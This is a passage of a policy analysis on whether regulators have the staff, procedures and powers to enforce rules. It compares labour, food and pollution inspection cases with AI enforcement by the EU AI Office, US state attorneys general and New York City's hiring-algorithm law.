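In the second of these years, the office issued only two decisions on time. Although the state had authorised 78.5 more posts, the number of people working had fallen by one.

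Kuang (2026) reports in *It's supposed to be easy to make your boss pay up* that hundreds of millions of dollars for labour enforcement, from workers' lawsuits against employers, went unspent while vacancies rose. The state lent some of the money to its general budget. A shortage of funds was therefore not the main obstacle. According to CalMatters, business and labour groups agreed that more of the money could be spent on hiring staff.

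The office struggled to fill its authorised posts. It began more than 300 recruitments from April 2021 and cancelled 135 of them, generally because they had taken over six months and the list of eligible candidates had expired. In one case the office made its offer on the last working day before the deadline, and the candidate turned it down. Pay was another problem, since hearing officers earned $4,000 a month less than state administrative law judges doing similar work.

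The State Auditor concluded that inadequate staffing was the primary cause of the delays. Offices with many vacancies did tend to have large backlogs, and the Oakland office had more than 3,000 unassigned claims after its only deputy, who investigated claims, retired. But the Santa Rosa office had a backlog with no vacancies, and the number of filled posts hardly changed between the two years in the table, while the number of decisions fell by almost half. (Decisions are only part of the unit's output, since many claims settle.) Some of the fall may be due to turnover and to new laws that made claims more complicated. The backlog also created more work, because people kept phoning to ask about their claims, and the staff who answered had less time to decide them.

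Procedure was a large part of the problem. The office had 30 days to decide whether a claim needed a hearing, but it first required a settlement conference, which the law did not. It gave the parties 45 to 60 days' notice of the conference, so it would have missed the deadline however many staff it had. One or both parties missed nearly 40% of the conferences, and only 16% of the claims scheduled for one settled there. The auditors estimated that dropping the compulsory conference would cut the number of posts the unit needed to clear its backlog and handle new claims from 892 to 702, a reduction larger than the unit's entire staff.

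In updates published by the State Auditor, the California Labor Commissioner's Office reports that it had filled 210 of 269 posts by April 2026. It also moved the checking and registering of new claims to one central group, and the backlog at this first stage fell from about 30,000 claims to 10,000 in six months. The office supplied these figures, and some of the claims may now be waiting at the next stage. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Delays at California Labor Commissioner's Office Incentivize Employer Wage Theft* (2026) reports that none of the 472 clients it had represented since 2018 received a decision within the legal limit. KQED's *Lawsuit Pressuring California to Decide Wage-Theft Claims Faster Moves Forward* reports that in September 2026 a judge allowed a lawsuit over the delays to go ahead.

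Long delays also make employers less willing to settle. California Rural Legal Assistance found that settlements declined as delays grew, which would leave more claims to decide and worsen the backlog. Kleiman described a similar swamping of enforcement.

Winning a case did not guarantee payment either. When workers asked the office to collect a court judgment, it recovered the full amount only 12% of the time. A 2015 law had given the office debt-collecting powers similar to those of banks. KQED's *California Wage-Theft Law Needs More Enforcement Muscle, Advocates Say* reports that workers recovered more as a result, but that some employers still never pay. The auditors found that staff did not consistently use all the collection methods they had.

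It is therefore fair to say that the office lacked capacity, as long as capacity includes procedures. A larger budget would have done little until the office could fill its posts and stop wasting its existing staff's time.

### Restaurant inspections in King County

Inspectors who do reach a workplace or restaurant may disagree about what they find. The public health department in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, must apply the state's food safety rules to 11,000 permitted establishments, according to Elias and Ho's *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*.

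Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, had already examined restaurant grades in San Diego and New York in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and in New York a good score did little to predict how clean the restaurant would be at its next inspection. The Association of Food and Drug Officials (AFDO, 2020) published slides from King County that list these as key findings behind the county's work on consistency. Because a restaurant's condition can change between visits, measuring how much of the variation came from the inspectors required sending two of them to the same kitchen at the same time.

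The county and Ho tested peer review in a randomised trial that began in 2014, which Ho reported in *Does Peer Review Work?*. They randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to take part, and for 16 weeks each of these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection and scored violations separately, according to *Physician, Review Thyself!* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The county then used their disagreements to identify the rules that caused the most confusion and to train staff on them.

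In this study, inspectors disagreed 60% of the time about identical conditions. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out on their own. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations, and it appeared to make different inspectors' results more alike. Peer review took about 16 working days per inspector, during which the pairs still inspected restaurants.

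The trial eased a measurement problem. The county already had the legal power to act and inspectors in the kitchens, but the inspectors did not agree on what counted as a violation. Hiring more of them without fixing this would have produced more inspections of the same uneven quality. However, the trial measured violations, not illness. Some of the increase in recorded violations could also come from inspectors becoming stricter instead of more accurate, although the greater consistency makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

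### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tests what happens when an agency simply carries out more inspections, which none of the American cases does. The experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the environmental regulator often failed to inspect plants at the minimum frequency it was supposed to. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers helped the regulator raise inspections to that minimum, which roughly doubled the inspection rate. They also required it to assign the extra inspections at random, so its officials could not choose which plants received them.

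The experiment succeeded by the usual measures of an agency's activity. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect the treated plants and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution standards. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties. The treated plants complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall significantly.

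Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the random inspections mainly to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The random inspections mostly reached plants that were less likely to be extreme polluters, and the regulator seldom imposed heavy penalties on plants that were not extreme polluters. Using simulations based on a model of the regulator's choices, they estimate that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

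The experiment measured the value of additional random inspections, but an agency with more staff would normally let them choose some of their targets, so it is sometimes easy to read too much into the results. But the regulator was already visiting the plants it most suspected, so further visits it chose itself would probably have achieved less than the earlier ones. Better information might have helped more. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Private auditors' reports were not much help, because an earlier experiment in the same state had shown that auditors paid by the plants often understated pollution.

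The Gujarat result is disappointing compared with OSHA's inspections, which did reduce injuries. The two programmes differed in many ways, one of which is that OSHA's inspectors worked from a list of high-injury workplaces, where there was a lot to find.

The results from Gujarat and King County also suggest that staff discretion is more useful for some decisions than for others. Gujarat's officials did better when they could choose which plants to visit, but King County's inspectors did better with less room to interpret the food code for themselves. An agency can let investigators follow their suspicions while holding them all to the same definition of a breach.

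### How far the comparison with AI holds

Both American audits began with requests from legislators, who tend to ask about programmes that seem to be in trouble, so the audits show how mandates fail but not how often. The comparison with AI is also closer for laws on hiring software, which resemble food inspection, than for laws on the few developers of the most capable models.

Water systems test their own water, and AI companies usually supply the facts about their own products, so regulators in both fields rely on self-reported data. GAO (1991) told Congress that some water systems had falsified data and manipulated test results. Later audits found that even honest reports could sit in a state's files without anyone acting on them. Similar gaps appear when governments report on themselves, as with deaths in custody. An AI agency should expect its reports to go unused too if it doesn't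 assign people to read them. It would also need the underlying test results and logs for a sample of companies, because EPA auditors could find the missing violations only by going back to the original data.

Discretion over scope is likely to cause more trouble with AI than it did with water. States had a list of water systems, but an employer may decide for itself whether its software falls under the law, and an agency may not know that it did. The California departments that reported having no high-risk automated systems had this discretion. Officials will also have to interpret phrases such as "substantially assists". If trained inspectors can disagree so often about conditions in a kitchen, AI investigators will probably disagree about these phrases too. An AI agency could cheaply copy King County by having two investigators classify the same systems separately and discuss the cases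 where they differ. Nobody has tested whether this works as well for software.

The problem of vacancies applies most directly to AI enforcement. A new AI unit inside a state government may have to recruit through procedures like California's, and its candidates can often earn far more at a technology company. The number of posts a legislature authorises is therefore a poor measure of the unit's capacity. The number of people at work is a better measure, although at the Labor Commissioner's Office output fell even while that number stayed the same.

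Other features of AI should make enforcement easier. An office that oversees only a few developers can deal with them directly, without 50 states and thousands of local systems in between, which avoids many of the agreements that worried Pressman and Wildavsky. Drinking water regulators have a smaller advantage of the same kind, since 8% of community systems supply about 82% of customers. However, a large developer can afford to contest every information request, which a restaurant owner rarely does.

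Remote access could lower the cost of inspection. A food inspector has to travel to each kitchen, but an AI investigator with the legal right to query a system could run the same test on many products from one office and repeat it after every update. The agency could then learn which systems perform worst, information that Gujarat's regulator lacked about its plants. It could also automate some of the routine comparisons that state water officials failed to make. But the agency would need an agreed test, and testing a vendor's product doesn't show whether an employer rejects everyone below a certain score or asks a manager to review the results.

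Fast technical change makes an agency's work harder. The safe temperature for a refrigerator stays the same for years, so training an inspector to check it stays useful for a long time. AI guidance and training need frequent revision, and EPA guidance was sometimes late even for rules about well-understood contaminants. Job descriptions can take even longer to revise, so an AI agency could end up recruiting for skills it had needed years earlier. The Labor Commissioner's parent department hired a consultant in 2022 to study whether its job categories were too narrow, and the first revised category took effect in November 2025, according to the State Auditor's updates.

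## Who enforces AI rules, and with what staff and powers

Agencies that enforce AI rules supervise very different numbers of companies, so their headcounts are hard to interpret on their own. The EU AI Office has more than 140 employees and supervises a few dozen developers. Colorado's legislature has paid for 0.4 of an extra employee to help enforce a law on automated decisions that applies to businesses across the state.

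### The EU AI Office

National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act, but only the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

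*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers over AI developers. The office can demand technical documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the EU market. A developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

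A fine of that size can deter even if the office rarely imposes it. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If complying costs €5 million a year, it saves the developer money whenever the yearly chance of the maximum fine is above 1.7%. Actual fines may be much lower, and the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. Even so, the office's legal powers are probably not its main constraint.

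Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that by mid-2026 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The figures come from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The total overstates the number of enforcers, because the office also has units that promote research and socially useful applications of AI.

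Several people have estimated how many staff the office needs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These estimates come from people who want strong enforcement, and there is no caseload yet to check them against.

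Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the office with METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models. METR employs 30 people and concentrates on the risks from AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little human supervision. The comparison suggests that 40 people cannot test every important model for every risk. But the office does not have to do all the testing itself, since it can appoint outside experts and demand the developer's own test results. It still needs enough expertise to notice when those results are wrong.

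The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit experts. In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and officials felt pressure to balance nationalities.

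The EU's AI Office pays senior technical staff less than the UK's AI Security Institute and far less than leading AI companies. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for these staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the institute, and $241,000 to $422,000 in the companies' European offices. AI Office staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with the institute but hardly affects the gap with the companies. The institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, though unlike the AI Office it had no AI law to enforce.

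The office has since grown from about 125 people in late 2025 to more than 140 and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. So far, the office has filled new posts more successfully than California's Labor Commissioner's Office did. But the AI Office may still lack enough computing power to test the largest models. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for obtaining it, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

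### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models.

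Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions the Commission sent to AI companies. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions. Virkkunen did not name the companies at the time. She said some developers received no security questions because the Commission had already been talking to them closely.

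The copyright requests show how a disclosure rule can save staff time. The AI Office could tell which companies to write to by seeing which summaries were missing, without examining any models. The security questions are harder to follow up because staff must judge whether the answers are true and whether the precautions are good enough. State water officials in the United States could interpret the test results they received and still missed most of the monitoring violations. The AI Office has far fewer companies to watch, but each answer takes more skill to assess.

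A company that ignores a request does not face an immediate fine. The Commission can send a second, stronger request, and a fine can follow if the company ignores that too. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. In September a spokesman described the Commission's strongest power, saying it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

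It is too early to tell whether any of this has changed what developers do. The Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year either, and Christoph notes that the team handling them was larger and had experience from competition cases. No fines by August 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of failure. Whether the office has evaluated a model itself or obtained a binding commitment would be better evidence.

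### California and New York

California and New York have laws that require large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so enforcers in the two states have the same few developers to oversee.

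California divides the work among existing offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions need updating. Its advice deserves some scrutiny because the department failed to find any high-risk automated systems in state agencies.

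New York has created two teams. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services, registers developers, receives their incident reports and publishes an annual report on model safety. Its first full-time hire, a deputy director from an AI security company, was announced in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT had opened registration by mid-November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

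The second team is in the attorney general's office, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the new unit will lead enforcement of the act, help enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, develop policy proposals and advise the office's other investigators. The article names the unit's head, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, but gives no headcount or budget. The unit's other duties may leave it much less time for frontier developers than its size suggests.

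In both states, the maximum penalties could limit enforcement more than staffing does. If a duty costs a developer $5 million a year, a single $1 million penalty is cheaper than complying, even if California is certain to prove the breach. More investigators would not change this, because they cannot raise the penalty for one violation above $1 million. In practice, developers may have more reason to comply than this example suggests, because the attorney general might find several violations, publishing a safety document probably costs far less than $5 million, and a lawsuit would embarrass the company. The low maximum matters most for expensive duties, such as keeping a promise to run extensive safety tests before releasing a model.

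### National authorities in the EU

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as screening job applicants, apply to a far larger group of developers and deployers. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess certain systems before sale. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states.

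Yet member states had notified the Commission of around 2,000 market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. The two figures count different things. The AI Act applies to AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and the authorities that check those products automatically become responsible for the AI in them. The 2,000 therefore include the Greek recycling agency and a regional economic inspectorate in Madeira, and they did not have to hire anyone who understands AI to be listed. Naming a national contact point, by contrast, requires a new decision about who will coordinate AI enforcement, and often a new law.

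More recently, Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, searched national laws and decrees in the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. By 1 September 2026 he had identified 72 bodies with a dedicated role under the Act, including 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities. Only Bulgaria and Iceland still had no defined structure. Some of the 72 did not yet appear in the Commission's databases, so the March figure probably understated how many countries had chosen an authority. Being named in a law or decree does not show that an authority has staff.

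Information on staff is scarce. Gardhouse and colleagues found that member states were still deciding the size of their authorities, and that a German draft law from September 2025 proposed 100 posts. National authorities must also run a help desk and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new systems under supervision, so only some of those employees would investigate companies. Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that member states must simultaneously encourage innovation, explain the law, supervise companies and punish violations. Experience from finance suggests that sandboxes use a lot of staff time and help only a few companies.

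About two thirds of the countries in Cabas Arráiz's count have divided enforcement among existing regulators, such as those for banking and data protection. A banking regulator already knows its banks and has inspectors who visit them, which should help it find out who uses AI. But each regulator needs some AI expertise, and they compete with each other and with Brussels for the same people. They may also interpret the law differently. If a national authority takes action against a system, another authority or the Commission can object, and the Commission then decides whether the action was justified.

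National authorities have formal powers to demand documents and data, make unannounced inspections, impose fines and order a company to withdraw a system. In some circumstances they can also demand source code, though CMS doubts that most authorities could interpret it. The law's unclear scope may be a bigger problem. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts tried to classify 106 uses of AI under the Act and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. Companies mostly classify their own systems, so an authority could spend much of its time arguing with companies about whether they are covered.

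### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, so national authorities do not have to enforce them yet. The EU gave final approval to the delay in June 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that came into force in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Most systems in the first group that are on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, so older hiring software could remain outside the rules for years.

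The official explanation for the delay is that the necessary technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, and the standards are supposed to explain how companies can show that theirs are. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* attributes the new dates to missing standards and support measures. Gardhouse and colleagues also call late standards a key factor, and report that the standards were expected in the last quarter of 2026, after the original deadline. But their evidence is the amendment's own preamble, and legislators have an interest in presenting a delay as a technical necessity.

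The choice of which rules to postpone suggests that missing standards mattered more than missing authorities, though three sets of rules are a small sample. The high-risk rules were postponed, but enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on time. So did the duty to label AI-generated content and tell people when they are talking to a machine, apart from a four-month grace period for marking the output of older systems. National authorities will enforce much of that duty, and they were no better prepared for it than for the high-risk rules. However, the rules on general-purpose models and on labelling each had a code of practice that set out what companies should do, while the high-risk rules had no equivalent. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that more than 180 organisations had signed the code on AI-generated content by August.

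Industry pressure probably mattered too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Omnibus also gave companies relief that late standards cannot explain, such as a narrower definition of a safety component, fewer duties for makers of machinery and lighter requirements for firms with up to 750 employees. The EU chose to postpone even though the Commission could have written its own technical specifications if the standards bodies failed. But the same amendments banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, so legislators were not simply granting companies' requests.

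Christoph describes an earlier version of the proposal, in which the length of the delay depended on when standards and assessment bodies were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for some systems. The final version fixed the dates. If the standards arrive by the end of 2026, companies will have about a year to apply them, which is generous but not absurd. The lack of standards probably made some delay hard to avoid, while industry pressure probably helped determine its length and what came with it. The two causes are also hard to separate because companies supply most of the members of the committee that writes the standards.

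The Omnibus also moved some work from national authorities to the AI Office. The office is now solely responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a model developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect these companies remotely or on site, and can recover its costs when it establishes a breach. The specialists who supervise the models will have to do this new work too. The Parliament's summary says the office will get "adequate" resources but gives no figure.

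### State attorneys general

In most American states, the attorney general enforces AI rules for ordinary businesses alongside many other duties. Colorado is the clearest example. In 2024 it passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, but never implemented it. The AI company xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and the state suspended enforcement (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The legislature then replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*).

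The new law gives people a right to ask for human review when an automated system contributes to a decision against them. The legislature's budget staff first estimated that enforcement would require $100,403 and 0.8 of a full-time employee in the 2026–27 budget year. After receiving new information from the state's Department of Law, which the attorney general runs, they reduced the estimate to $46,190 and 0.4 of an employee (McLeer 2026, *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis*). If one investigator can close 25 cases a year, as in the earlier example, 0.4 of an investigator can close ten.

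That figure slightly overstates the shortage. The law will apply for only half of the budget year, and the attorney general's consumer protection and antitrust section had about 45 employees in 2024, some of whom could help. But they also handle scams, mergers and the section's other work. The department must also write detailed rules before the law takes effect, so the initial 0.4 of a full-time position may leave little time for cases.

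Colorado's law also limits what extra staff could achieve. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible. A company that corrects the violation in that time pays no penalty, however likely it was to be caught, so it can wait for a letter before complying. The law makes an exception for knowing or repeated violations, but the state would have to prove what the company knew. More staff would therefore get more violations corrected but do little to deter companies that the attorney general has not contacted.

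The attorney general's announced priorities may weaken deterrence further. In October the office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026) quotes this statement in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a response from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He complains that the statement is too vague to rely on and does not bind the office, and he wants a grace period of at least a year. Kleiman recommends announcing priorities that threaten one identifiable group at a time, but Colorado's attorney general has threatened only the worst offenders, so a careless employer has reason to think it is safe.

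Texas's AI law took effect in January 2026, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Companies have 60 days to correct violations that can be corrected, and each violation that cannot be corrected carries a penalty of up to $200,000. The law mostly bans specific harmful uses, such as intentional discrimination, and places few routine duties on private companies. This leaves Texas with fewer companies to check regularly, but intent is hard to prove.

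The table compares the main enforcers.

| Enforcer | Task | Staff or budget | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models; some AI systems and large platforms | Over 140 people, over 40 of them on safety | Demand documents, test models, order withdrawal; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California emergency services office and attorney general | Large frontier developers | Existing offices with many other duties | Receive reports; sue for up to $1 million per violation |
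| New York's DIGIT and attorney general's AI unit | Large frontier developers | DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026 | Register developers; sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU national authorities | High-risk systems, from December 2027 | Varies; a German draft proposed 100 posts | Inspect, demand data, order withdrawal; for most breaches, fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
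| Colorado attorney general | Businesses that use automated systems in important decisions, from January 2027 | 0.4 of an extra employee; section of about 45 | Sue under consumer protection law after a 60-day correction period |
| Texas attorney general | Banned uses of AI | Privacy and technology team that began with over $5 million | Sue for up to $200,000 per violation |

A survey by the states' chief information officers shows a wider shortage of money and staff for AI. StateScoop reports that 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The respondents manage state governments' own use of AI, so the survey is only indirect evidence about enforcement against companies.

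### Whether money becomes cases

Texas offers some evidence that a bigger budget produces more enforcement. When its privacy law was about to take effect in 2024, the legislature gave the attorney general more than $5 million to enforce it. The privacy association IAPP reports that about $1 million was for salaries and nearly $4 million was for outside services, apparently mostly for a data system. The office hired privacy specialists to work with its experienced consumer lawyers. Within a few months, the team announced investigations into data brokers, children's safety and misleading claims about generative AI.

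The team is also associated with a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta over biometric data, which IAPP calculates could pay for a $5 million annual budget for 280 years. But the team inherited the case, so this calculation is not a fair measure of what its funding achieved. Texas legislators presumably funded the team because they wanted more enforcement, and an attorney general who shared that aim might have opened some of the investigations without the extra money. Still, the speed of the new cases suggests that a lack of staff had limited enforcement. Investigations are only the first step in enforcement, and IAPP has no data on whether Texan companies changed their behaviour.

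Staffing in other states suggests that an enforcement team may have a minimum useful size. Several states with new privacy laws have assigned two lawyers and a technologist to them, which IAPP thinks is necessary to investigate companies and educate the public at the same time. Utah and Virginia have a single lawyer and generally rely on joining cases with other states. The evidence is informal, but one person would plausibly struggle to run an investigation while also answering the public's questions. Colorado's 0.4 of an employee would be below this minimum without help from the rest of the section.

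More funding for a regulator can take years to affect enforcement, as it did in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for many large American technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its budget grew from about €12 million in 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, to about €28 million in 2024. It did not fine a large technology company under the GDPR until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. Much larger fines followed, including €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025.

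More staff probably helped Ireland finish these cases, but staffing does not explain the size of the fines. The Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and raised this to €225 million after the other EU regulators objected. It did not want to fine Meta in the 2023 case, but the other regulators required it to. The investigators had already established the breaches, so capacity was not the obstacle at that stage. The regulators disagreed about how severely to punish the breaches, which is closer to a question of political will. Companies have also appealed against the largest fines, and Ireland cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it.

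If national AI authorities develop at the same pace as data protection authorities did under the GDPR, those that begin work in December 2027 would impose their first significant fines in mid-2030. They could be faster, because many are existing regulators with trained investigators, but a government that waits until 2027 to hire specialists will probably start slowly. The GDPR also shows the value of letting other regulators challenge a lenient one. The Commission decides alone on general-purpose models, which avoids long disputes between countries but removes that check.

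### Federal attempts to override state laws

American states may lose some of their enforcement role before they have built much capacity. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stops them. Congress could do so by pre-empting state rules, which means replacing them with national ones. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would pre-empt state AI laws and authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, StateScoop reports. The bill was still a discussion draft in November 2026.

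In September two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. It would allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A 30-day violation could then cost a developer $7.5 million, while the maximum for a single violation in California is $1 million.

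A well-funded national body could improve enforcement against frontier developers, since one team of specialists is easier to recruit than several competing ones. The case for a national body is weaker for software used in hiring and similar systems, because a federal agency would have to supervise far more businesses than any state does. Pre-emption would reduce enforcement of the rules on these systems if Congress removed the states' powers without paying for a replacement. Even the possibility of pre-emption makes it harder for states to build capacity, because they have less reason to hire specialists, and specialists have less reason to apply, when the law may not last.

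## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Most of the enforcers described so far have only just started work on AI, but New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144, a law on hiring software, since July 2023. Researchers have searched employers' websites for the audits that the law requires, analysed the ones they found and interviewed auditors. State auditors have examined the department's work. Their findings together form the fullest public record of a local agency enforcing an AI rule.

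### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the law does not require the employer to offer one.

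The bias audit itself is a short calculation, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In the department's example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

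US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might face a discrimination case under another.

The law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The city's *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets the usual amounts at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for later ones. A violation appears to count as a second only if the employer has admitted, settled or lost an earlier case within two years. On that reading, an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year before its first case would owe $375 a day,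 or about $137,000. At the top rate, a year of violations would cost $547,500. Both sums are far above the $20,000 compliance cost assumed in the earlier example, so low fines do not look like the law's main weakness.

### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DCWP's 2023 rule narrows this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgement.

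A company that bases 40% of a hiring decision on a software score, 30% on the CV and 30% on the interview needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, it no longer needs one, as long as the score never overrules anything else. The same software may still score every applicant. Whether the law applies therefore depends on how managers weigh information, which neither an applicant nor an inspector can see on a website.

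Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*, conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. DCWP said it changed its first draft to give the definition "greater focus". Employers also had practical objections to the law. The hospital group NYU Langone wrote in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, and that waiting ten business days before screening them would delay urgent hiring.

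### Null compliance

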